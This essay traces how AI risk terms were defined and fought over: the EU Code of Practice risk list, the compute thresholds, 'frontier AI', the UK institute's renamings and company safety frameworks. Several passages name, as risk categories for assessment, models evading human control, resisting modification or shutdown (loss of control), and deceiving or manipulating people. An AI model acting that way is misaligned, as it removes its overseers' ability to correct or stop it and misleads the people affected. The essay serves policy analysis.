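The Act left the details to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and around 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on the safety and security chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The list of risks that every signatory had to assess changed between versions.

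| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| AI automating AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of oversight | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
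| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Signatories must consider it |
| Privacy violations | Optional | Signatories must consider them | Optional | Signatories must consider them |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Signatories must consider them | Optional | Signatories must consider them |

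The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, gives the final definitions of the four compulsory risks. CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks, and a model contributes to it by making weapons significantly easier to obtain or more harmful. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through personalised deception.

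Discrimination had a weak place on the list of systemic risks even while it was compulsory to assess. The Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that the first draft dealt with bias last and narrowly (CDT, 2024). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) then attributed large-scale discrimination to "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies, and excluded deliberate misuse. It described manipulation as specific to high-impact capabilities such as persuasion. Since the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities, this wording made discrimination easier to remove from the list than manipulation.

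In a note in the December draft, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, questioned whether the list of systemic risks belonged in the Code. It suggested that its own guidelines might be a better place, because "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that did not sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code, which is voluntary. Companies that refuse to sign still have to assess systemic risks under the Act, but they have not agreed to treat the four risks on the list as systemic.

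### The dispute over discrimination

The third draft, of March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. Signatories had to set risk tiers only for the four compulsory risks. These tiers were levels of danger with corresponding safeguards. The drafters argued that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms.

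CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) answered this law by law. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Data protection law applies to AI models case by case. The AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems do not apply to every product built on a powerful model, and they require a provider to manage only the risks it can reduce through the system's design or technical information. The firm selling the system may be unable to remove bias that comes from the underlying model.

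The drafters' argument is somewhat persuasive for a hiring tool. The tool's provider already has high-risk duties under the Act and can choose another model if it finds bias it cannot correct. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot that recommends lower salaries to women than to men. That use may not be high-risk, and the firm offering the chatbot may know little about how the model was trained.

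CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups and researchers, responded to two other reasons for the change. The first was that the Code should be easy for companies to follow because it resembled safety policies they already had. The signatories, who included the Ada Lovelace Institute and 5Rights Foundation, replied that all but one of those policies failed to address human rights meaningfully. The second was that harms to rights arise more clearly in finished systems than in models. The signatories replied that the Act gives model providers duties even when companies further down the chain have duties too.

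The Act's lead negotiators also wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, on 25 March. They argued that a risk could be systemic because of a model's reach or its negative effects, and that the definition needed no further narrowing. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues took this to mean that wide adoption alone could create a systemic risk. That reading is hard to reconcile with the definition, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities whatever the model's reach. But the drafters could not easily exclude discrimination as a class, because the legislators had named it in Recital 110. The definition and the recital fit together best if discrimination counts as a systemic risk in some cases but not others.

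Some critics wanted a shorter compulsory list. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation. It argued that manipulation depends on how a company deploys a model, is hard to measure in the model alone and is already subject to a ban elsewhere in the Act. These arguments resemble those against listing discrimination, but the drafters kept manipulation. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, wrote in its *EU AI Act* comments of March 2025 that cyber offence was by far the most concrete of the four listed risks, and warned that the list would exclude smaller developers and researchers.

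The drafters withdrew the word "optional" but did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list. The final Code requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and privacy. It also adds "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk, where rights had previously appeared only in connection with a model's tendencies.

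### What signatories must do about other risks

As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, signatories must always assess the four specified risks and must also look for others. For the four, a signatory does not have to ask whether the risk is systemic. For any other risk, it follows a process before releasing the model:

1. It lists risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using information about incidents and similar models.
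2. It examines the nature and sources of each one. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale.
3. It develops scenarios for each risk that passes, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.

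A risk that passes the second step gets nearly the same treatment as the four specified risks. The main difference is that the company can use other criteria where measurable risk tiers are unsuitable, which it cannot do for those four.

Suppose a new model ranks one ethnic group unfairly in 8 percent of test applications, and an older model does the same. On the middle reading of "specific to", the provider could conclude that its model's advanced capabilities have not increased the risk, and stop at the second step, even if the bias would affect millions of applicants. If the new model's rate were 16 percent because it had become better at inferring ethnicity from writing style, the case for treating the risk as systemic would be much stronger. CDT cites research that found a similar pattern, in which larger language models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced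 against people who use it.

The provider is the first to judge whether a risk is systemic, and it has a financial reason to decide that it is not. It must report its risk assessment to the AI Office, but an official who disagrees has to argue about the meaning of "specific to". Officials do not need to make that argument for CBRN, which is one of the four risks the Code lists. The list therefore matters even though the Code does not formally limit systemic risk to those four.

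### The July 2025 guidelines

In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), officials promised separate guidance on which models and companies the rules covered. The Commission issued those guidelines in July 2025. They address whether a model is general-purpose and who counts as its provider, which are questions that come before the list of risks.

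The Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP applies to models that generate language and to those that turn text into images or video. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with a billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would be just above the threshold. BERT, which the Stanford researchers called a foundation model, would be far below it. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

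Many companies adapt someone else's model, and the guidelines set a test for when such a company becomes a provider itself. It does so if the compute it uses for the modification exceeds one third of the compute used to train the original. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model, so the line for modifying that model is:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A law firm that trained the model further on 10 billion tokens of contracts would use about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute used in the original training, so it would not become a provider. To become one, it would have to train the whole model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens.

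If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines substitute one third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modification using 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore leave Meta as the only provider of Llama 3, whose compute is public, but could make the modifier a provider if the original model's compute were unknown and could not be estimated. The one-third test also allows larger modifications as the original model's compute grows. A company could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the estimated compute of GPT-4, to modify a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and still be below the threshold.

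The test protects small firms from duties meant for large developers, but compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards. The Code partly covers this by listing "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of systemic risk that the original provider must take into account.

### The "most advanced" models and the "Union market"

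Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act is conceptually mistaken to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. In finance, where the term became established, a risk is systemic if one failure can spread and destabilise the whole system. A small bank or an old piece of software can start such a failure. Likewise, image models well behind the frontier have powered "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. They also point out that when better models appear, an older one may no longer be among the most advanced, even if people use it exactly as before.

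In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado defends a relative definition because it keeps special duties for the few models that warrant them. Maldonado would leave discrimination to laws on how people use AI. Hacker and colleagues also accept that a law may place duties only on large or capable models, to spare small firms or save enforcement resources, but they object to presenting that choice as a fact about where systemic risk can arise. Defining systemic risk and the models with duties separately would answer their criticism without adding any companies to the Act's scope.

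The moving target is less of a problem for models than for risks, because the fixed compute threshold keeps older models in the stricter category by default, and risks have no similar default. If weaker models caught up in their ability to deceive people, then on the middle reading deception would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. Signatories to the Code would still have to assess its four listed risks if this happened to them, but discrimination and privacy have no such protection.

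The chairs of the safety chapter worried instead that the rules would cover too many models. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. These changes would keep the category small but make it harder for risks to rights to qualify as systemic.

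Hacker and colleagues' other main criticism is of the requirement that a risk have a "significant impact on the Union market". A narrow reading of the phrase would leave out harms to dignity or democracy that have little commercial effect. The Digital Services Act has no such condition, though it too is based on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. This objection is weaker than the one about advanced models. Article 3(65) allows the market impact to result from effects on fundamental rights, which would make little sense if only commercial losses counted. The Code also treats the risk of a biological attack as systemic, though such an attack is not primarily a market event. Hacker and colleagues favour a broad reading, in which the Union market includes the rights that EU law protects within it. If regulators read the phrase consistently, it excludes little, and "specific to"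 remains the main limit.

### Signatories, enforcement and the 2026 omnibus

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. Mistral had opposed binding rules for models two years earlier. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate this to the Commission in another way.

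The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine their providers until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Its best-known element was a delay for some of the rules on high-risk systems. By 30 April 2026, according to a note by the Council of the EU, negotiators had agreed on most of the text, with five topics left. The definition of systemic risk and the compute threshold were not among them. One topic indirectly concerned general-purpose models. It was whether the AI Office or national authorities should supervise a system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model.

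Another of the five was a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, harms that the third draft of the Code had made optional for providers to consider. The wording under discussion in April covered systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacked adequate safeguards. It contained no compute threshold and no comparison with the most advanced models, so it could reach a nudification app built on a small image model. The ban's broader reach supports the Code drafters' view that other rules can deal with such harms better than "systemic risk" can. But legislators needed a new rule to do this, which supports CDT's objection that existing rules left a gap.

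## "Frontier AI": from a 2023 white paper to government policy and company pledges

The EU's legislators preferred "general-purpose" to the AI industry's word "frontier", which other governments adopted. In July 2023 a white paper defined "frontier AI" as models that might endanger public safety. By November the term had appeared in company pledges to the White House, in the name of an industry body and in a declaration with 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the EU. The term referred to different sets of models in these texts.

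### "Frontier" before 2023

Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, notes that the Oxford English Dictionary's first example of "frontier" as an adjective for pioneering technology dates from 1955 and concerns guided missiles. The phrase "frontier AI" appears in news archives from about 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April, CIO Magazine described China as leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning".

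The earliest academic papers the blog found were from 2019 and were also by Chinese authors. One discussed AI in medicine and called for ethical guidelines. Another, on finance, counted expert systems as a frontier technology, although programmers had been building them since the 1970s. In these texts "frontier" meant advanced or promising, with no threshold. The ethical problems they raised came from how people might use AI.

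A more specific meaning appeared in May 2023. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) loosely defined frontier models as those that are close to or above the average capability of the most capable existing models, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A close copy of GPT-4 would therefore be capable enough to qualify but not different enough. They reasoned that more capable models can cause harm in more ways, and that researchers understand unfamiliar models less well. The paper was about "extreme" risks, such as those that could kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a model did not have to pose such a risk to be at the frontier.

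### The white paper's definition

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made danger part of the definition. It defined frontier models as very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put the public at "severe" risk. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities, think tanks and a law firm. Its examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, spreading personalised disinformation with little human instruction, and evading human control.

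The word "could" lets the definition cover a model before anyone has found dangerous capabilities in it. According to the white paper, no deployed model yet had such capabilities, so a definition limited to models that had them would have covered nothing in 2023. Later, it would have covered a model only after someone had found the danger, which might be too late. Users often discover abilities that a developer missed, by prompting a model differently or connecting it to other software. A model can also spread beyond its developer's control. Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several websites.

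The word "could" makes the definition cover harmless models too. Nobody can prove that a capable new model has no dangerous abilities, so almost any such model might qualify. "Frontier AI Regulation" accepted that any definition would probably include too many models. To protect small and academic developers, it suggested exempting all models trained with less than, for example, 10^26 FLOP, which was probably more than anyone had used at the time.

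The definition covers only foundation models, so it excludes dangerous models with a single purpose. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. They argued that narrower laws suit such models better, because their developers intend or at least foresee the harm and are easier to hold liable. That is true of someone who sets out to design poisons, but less convincing for a company that sells a drug-discovery tool to medical researchers and later learns that a customer has used it to look for nerve agents. A foundation model that someone could adapt to the same task would still count as frontier AI.

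The white paper avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because, according to a footnote, the EU AI Act and other legislation already used it. It treated frontier AI as a narrower class, with "relatively advanced and novel" capabilities. Like the European Parliament in June, the white paper started from foundation models, but it limited the category to those that might be dangerous.

Some of the white paper's authors preferred to define frontier development by its aim, as work intended to produce novel and broad capabilities. A regulator might apply this definition to any model trained with more compute than those already in use. The regulator would not have to assess the model's danger first, but the rules would be less closely tied to public safety. They would cover a harmless model if its capabilities were new and miss a dangerous one that only matched existing models.

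*Frontier AI Regulation* thus left "frontier" with two meanings, one based on danger and the other on comparison with other models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people who work on AI policy, notes that the two meanings will diverge over time. A future model could be powerful by 2023 standards and still lag behind its rivals on release. It would presumably be a frontier model under the white paper's main definition, but not in the usual sense.

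### Options for a legal definition

*Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI is not precise enough for regulation. Its appendix sets two requirements for a legal definition. The definition should cover only models that there is good reason to believe are dangerous, and developers should be able to tell before training a model whether it will be covered. These requirements were hard to meet together because no one had a rigorous way to predict a model's dangerous capabilities from its training plan.

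A law would first need to specify which capabilities are dangerous enough to regulate. An expert regulator could keep a list and revise it, but might extend it over the years until it overburdened developers, which "Frontier AI Regulation" called "regulatory creep". The legislature could limit this by telling the regulator what to consider, such as the probability and scale of the harm. The paper suggested a scale like the one in Britain's National Risk Register, but said the estimates would probably be difficult and contentious.

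The law would then need a way to identify planned models that might have those capabilities. One option was a compute threshold, for example 10^26 FLOP, the figure that President Biden's executive order used that October. The paper estimated that this much compute would cost around $100 million or more, so any company that reached the threshold could probably afford to comply. It suggested using a formula to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, much as some US laws adjust sums of money for inflation. If developers needed half as much compute each year to reach a given capability, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP after three years.

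Another option was to regulate only models likely to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe. This boundary would move the other way, exempting more models as regulators tested stronger ones and found them safe. But it is hard to predict which of two models will be more capable, because that depends partly on data and algorithms that developers may not want to reveal.

Openly released models create a loophole in any compute threshold. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publish it, and another could train it further with 2 × 10^25. The model's total would then exceed a threshold of 10^26, although neither company had used that much compute. The white paper suggested minimal requirements for releasing models trained with as little as a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released a year later, would have fallen within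 that range.

### How the meaning changed as the term spread

Governments and companies adopted the term within weeks, but most of them did not adopt the white paper's definition.

| Date | Text | Models at the frontier | Is danger part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | Close to or above the average of the most capable models, and different from others | No |
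| 6 July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | Highly capable foundation models | Yes, if the model *could* be dangerous |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | The best models then available; most model-specific pledges covered only more powerful ones | No |
| 26 July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Large models that exceed the most advanced existing ones | No |
| September 2023 | UK Frontier AI Taskforce | Highly capable foundation models | Yes, if the model *could* be dangerous |
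| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and some narrow AI | Only for narrow AI |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | General-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones | No |
| Later | Frontier Model Forum, revised | General-purpose models that outperform all those in wide use for at least 12 months | No |

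In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Their promises about particular models, such as testing them before release, largely applied to models beyond the existing frontier. Most of these promises therefore did not cover GPT-4, which was already in wide use. An article in Scientific American called the commitments "toothless" and criticized them for hinting at "theoretical apocalyptic threats" instead of real ones. The wording partly supports that complaint, because the promised testing was mainly for future products.

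Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. It defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model.

The Forum's later definition solved that problem with a 12-month rule. If model A comes out in January 2024 and a better model, B, in June, A is still at the frontier until June 2025, when B has been in wide use for a year. The rule allows several companies to have frontier models at once and gives each model a fairly clear date for leaving the category.

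The Bletchley Declaration came from the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. It applied the term "frontier" to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model could count without surpassing GPT-4. A month later, the EU's negotiators used the phrase "match or exceed" to define "high-impact capabilities" in the AI Act. The declaration also covered certain narrow AI systems that could cause harm, which the white paper had excluded. Under that wording, a specialised system for designing toxic molecules could be frontier AI.

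*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the Bletchley summit as the first time all the leading AI nations had signed a joint commitment on the technology's global risks. China did not sign the governments' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. But a Chinese start-up, Zhipu AI, joined OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and others in signing separate company pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

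In the Seoul commitments, these companies agreed to set the point at which a model's "severe" risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The white paper had used "severe" to define which models were at the frontier, whereas the commitments used it for risks that companies had to look for in those models. A company therefore had to check its leading model for severe risks even if it argued that the model was harmless. But each company could decide which risks were severe and how much risk was intolerable, and companies did so in their own safety frameworks.

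In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a definition much like the Forum's 12-month rule, applying "frontier" to general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". Four of them, including Brundage and Anderljung, had also worked on the 2023 white paper. The new paper's proposed audits would cover weapons and cyberattacks, but also false medical information, addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm. Because the paper defines the frontier by performance, it can include these harms without changing which models count as frontier.

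### Four names for one British institute

The British government used the white paper's danger-based definition longer than most. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to promote the "broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models" and give Britain capabilities of its own. That June, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government still promised safety research together with "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of these models.

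On 7 September 2023 the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the new name acknowledged the team's "role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported that the government defined frontier models as those with potential capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Anderljung and two co-authors had used the same words in a 10 July blog post about the white paper. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral body had to test models because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

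The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Its mandate was to test advanced systems so that sudden progress would not surprise Britain and humanity. *Our fourth progress report*, which the institute published before the Seoul summit, describes tests it ran in April 2024. They covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and systems that act autonomously.

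Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the fourth name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the press release, excerpted in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The release also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

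Ministers and their critics disagreed about whether the institute had dropped any of its work. Kyle told MPs that the new name better reflected priorities the staff had "always focused on", and that other parts of the department dealt with bias and discrimination (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported a real change, and quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, expressing concern.

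The April 2024 tests give Kyle some support, since none of the four subjects was bias, but one set of tests does not show everything the institute did or planned. Before February 2025, the institute could have taken up discrimination without contradicting its name or published remit. After that, its staff would have had to explain why they were working on a subject the government had expressly set aside.

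The last renaming also shifted the institute's remit further away from frontier models. A small image model can produce abusive images, and fraud does not require the most advanced chatbot. The government kept these harms in scope because they were crimes, however powerful the model involved had to be. It could have included discrimination on the same basis, since much discrimination is also unlawful in Britain.

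Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may have wanted to match the language of its American allies after Donald Trump's election. They quote Kara Frederick, a conservative technology specialist who became an assistant to Trump, calling the term "AI safety" "radioactive" in some conservative circles. The US government later also removed "safety" from the name of its own institute.

### Did the AI industry set the agenda?

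Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation who took part in it, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". Stilgoe thought the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, asked for evidence that OpenAI had coined the term. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the white paper, which had a few authors from OpenAI "but predominantly others".

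Stilgoe was wrong about the origin of the term "frontier AI". Chinese officials and academics were writing about frontier AI in 2018 and 2019, and the May 2023 paper on extreme risks, led by Google DeepMind rather than OpenAI, had already defined the frontier in technical terms.

The claim about the agenda is stronger. Eight of the white paper's 24 authors listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations, and four of those eight listed OpenAI. Two of the three people credited with major contributions that included writing worked at OpenAI, which also published the paper on its website. Ó hÉigeartaigh's description is correct as a count of authors, but it understates OpenAI's part in the work.

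Industry leaders also influenced the summit. Ritchie and colleagues report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international meeting on AI governance. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI. The committee was mainly concerned with algorithmic bias, privacy and the power of large technology companies, and considered the risks of superintelligent machines remote. The 2023 summit had a different subject, but the companies were not the only influence on that change. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, had given public warnings about AI.

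The white paper's proposals do not clearly favour the companies. The paper says self-regulation is unlikely to be enough and considers requiring licences to develop or deploy frontier models. Licensing would put costs on OpenAI and Google, but it could also keep out new competitors. The paper warns that its approach might concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that regulators who depended on industry expertise might come to favour industry. The White House commitments are better evidence of industry influence, because the companies accepted them voluntarily and the wording exempted the models they were already selling from most of the model-specific promises.

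Stilgoe and others also feared that the focus on frontier AI would draw attention away from harms that were already happening. They planned to discuss policing, workers' rights, education and the climate at a fringe event before the summit. Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated the objection, writing that governments should "urgently" address the risks of current systems and that frontier regulation should "complement and bolster" that work.

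Existing British regulators kept their responsibility for discrimination and privacy, so policy there did not clearly bear out the critics' fear that frontier rules would replace older ones. Nor did it clearly bear out the hope for binding frontier rules, because Britain had none. Sunak declined to "rush to regulate". Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bind "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but had not done so by July 2025. The word "frontier" helped determine what a well-funded testing institute studied, but developers' legal duties stayed the same.

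The philosopher Gina Helfrich (2024) argued in *The harms of terminology* for rejecting the term "frontier AI" altogether. Ritchie and colleagues include her article among the criticisms that frontier regulation concentrates on speculative risks to national security. Their account is not neutral, since one of them, Anderljung, led the 2023 white paper.

In the essay *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Nathan Sanders and the security specialist Bruce Schneier connect the word "frontier" with the American West. They argue that talk of a frontier gave settlers a "permission structure" for taking land and exploiting people, and that it could excuse AI companies in the same way. They compare the companies' use of copyrighted text to gold miners' claims on public land and water.

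*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* notes that "frontier" has been popular in Washington, from John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" to the proposed Endless Frontier Act, and says the word may suggest discovery and innovation. This explains part of the word's appeal, but it explains less about its use in regulation, because the white paper used "frontier" to mark out the models that needed more rules than others.

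The essay is more useful on what those rules leave out. For example, it describes how OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to review descriptions of violence and child abuse to help train its models. The workers suffered harm while helping to make some of the world's most advanced AI. Changing the definition of a frontier model would not have helped them, because the tests and thresholds attached to the term concern what a model might do once it exists.

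## "Catastrophic" and "severe" harm in AI companies' own safety frameworks

Companies carry out the Seoul commitments through safety frameworks, their published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. California and some other jurisdictions now require large developers to publish a framework, but the companies still choose most of the definitions and can change them.

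### How large is a catastrophe?

Anthropic's first policy defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation (for example, "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage") that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's first framework also called a risk catastrophic if it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or if it could lead to the death or severe harm of "many individuals", without specifying how many.

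The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. "Severe" is milder than "catastrophic" in everyday English, but OpenAI did not lower its threshold. It replaced "many" in the earlier definition with "thousands", which if anything makes the definition narrower.

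Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its figures. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 5,000 people would have met the 2023 figure, but it might not destabilise any global system. However, the policy can't require harm as large as its examples throughout, because one of its thresholds has a separate condition that the weapons involved could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. That condition would add little if every catastrophe had to be so large.

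Anthropic leaves numerical definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, to separate compliance documents, but it has proposed numbers for a federal law. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential draft, obtained by Politico, with thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The damage threshold is at least a hundred times smaller than the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Unlike a company, which can ask its own staff what they meant by "catastrophic", a regulator that wants to block a model needs a definition that will hold up in court.

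OpenAI also has a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It adopts the EU's term "systemic risk" and defines it as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from the company's most advanced models.

| Date | Framework | Term | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Catastrophic | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example |
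| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Catastrophic | Death or severe harm of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Severe | No figure | No figure |
| February 2025 | Meta, first version | Catastrophic | No figure | No figure |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
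| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Catastrophic | No general figure; the scale of COVID-19 for novel weapons | No figure |

### From a word to a test

A figure such as "thousands of people" does not tell an engineer whether a model is safe to release. Companies get from the definition to a decision in about five steps. OpenAI's rules on biological weapons show how this works:

1. OpenAI defines the harm, in this case thousands of people dead or gravely injured.
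2. It describes how AI could contribute to that harm. In one scenario, terrorists with a basic technical background make a biological weapon of a known type.
3. It sets a capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives such people meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021.
4. It tests the model for that capability, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results.
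5. If the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI must secure it against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

The harm figure matters mainly in the first two steps. In step 4, testers measure a skill that the company has already judged sufficient to cause harm on that scale, rather than estimating a death toll. If OpenAI halved its figure, the biology tests could stay the same, but other kinds of harm might qualify for testing.

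OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track. The capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and testers must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe and "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or as cheaply without frontier AI. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or could no longer prevent it. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inspire these criteria.

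The comparison in step 3 needs a fixed date. If OpenAI compared each new model with everything already available, including last year's models, each might add only a little and none would ever cross the threshold. OpenAI therefore compares its models with the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities instead compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time.

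Tests for dangerous capabilities have become harder to specify. Anthropic's 2023 policy set particular tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious. By February 2026, the company reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

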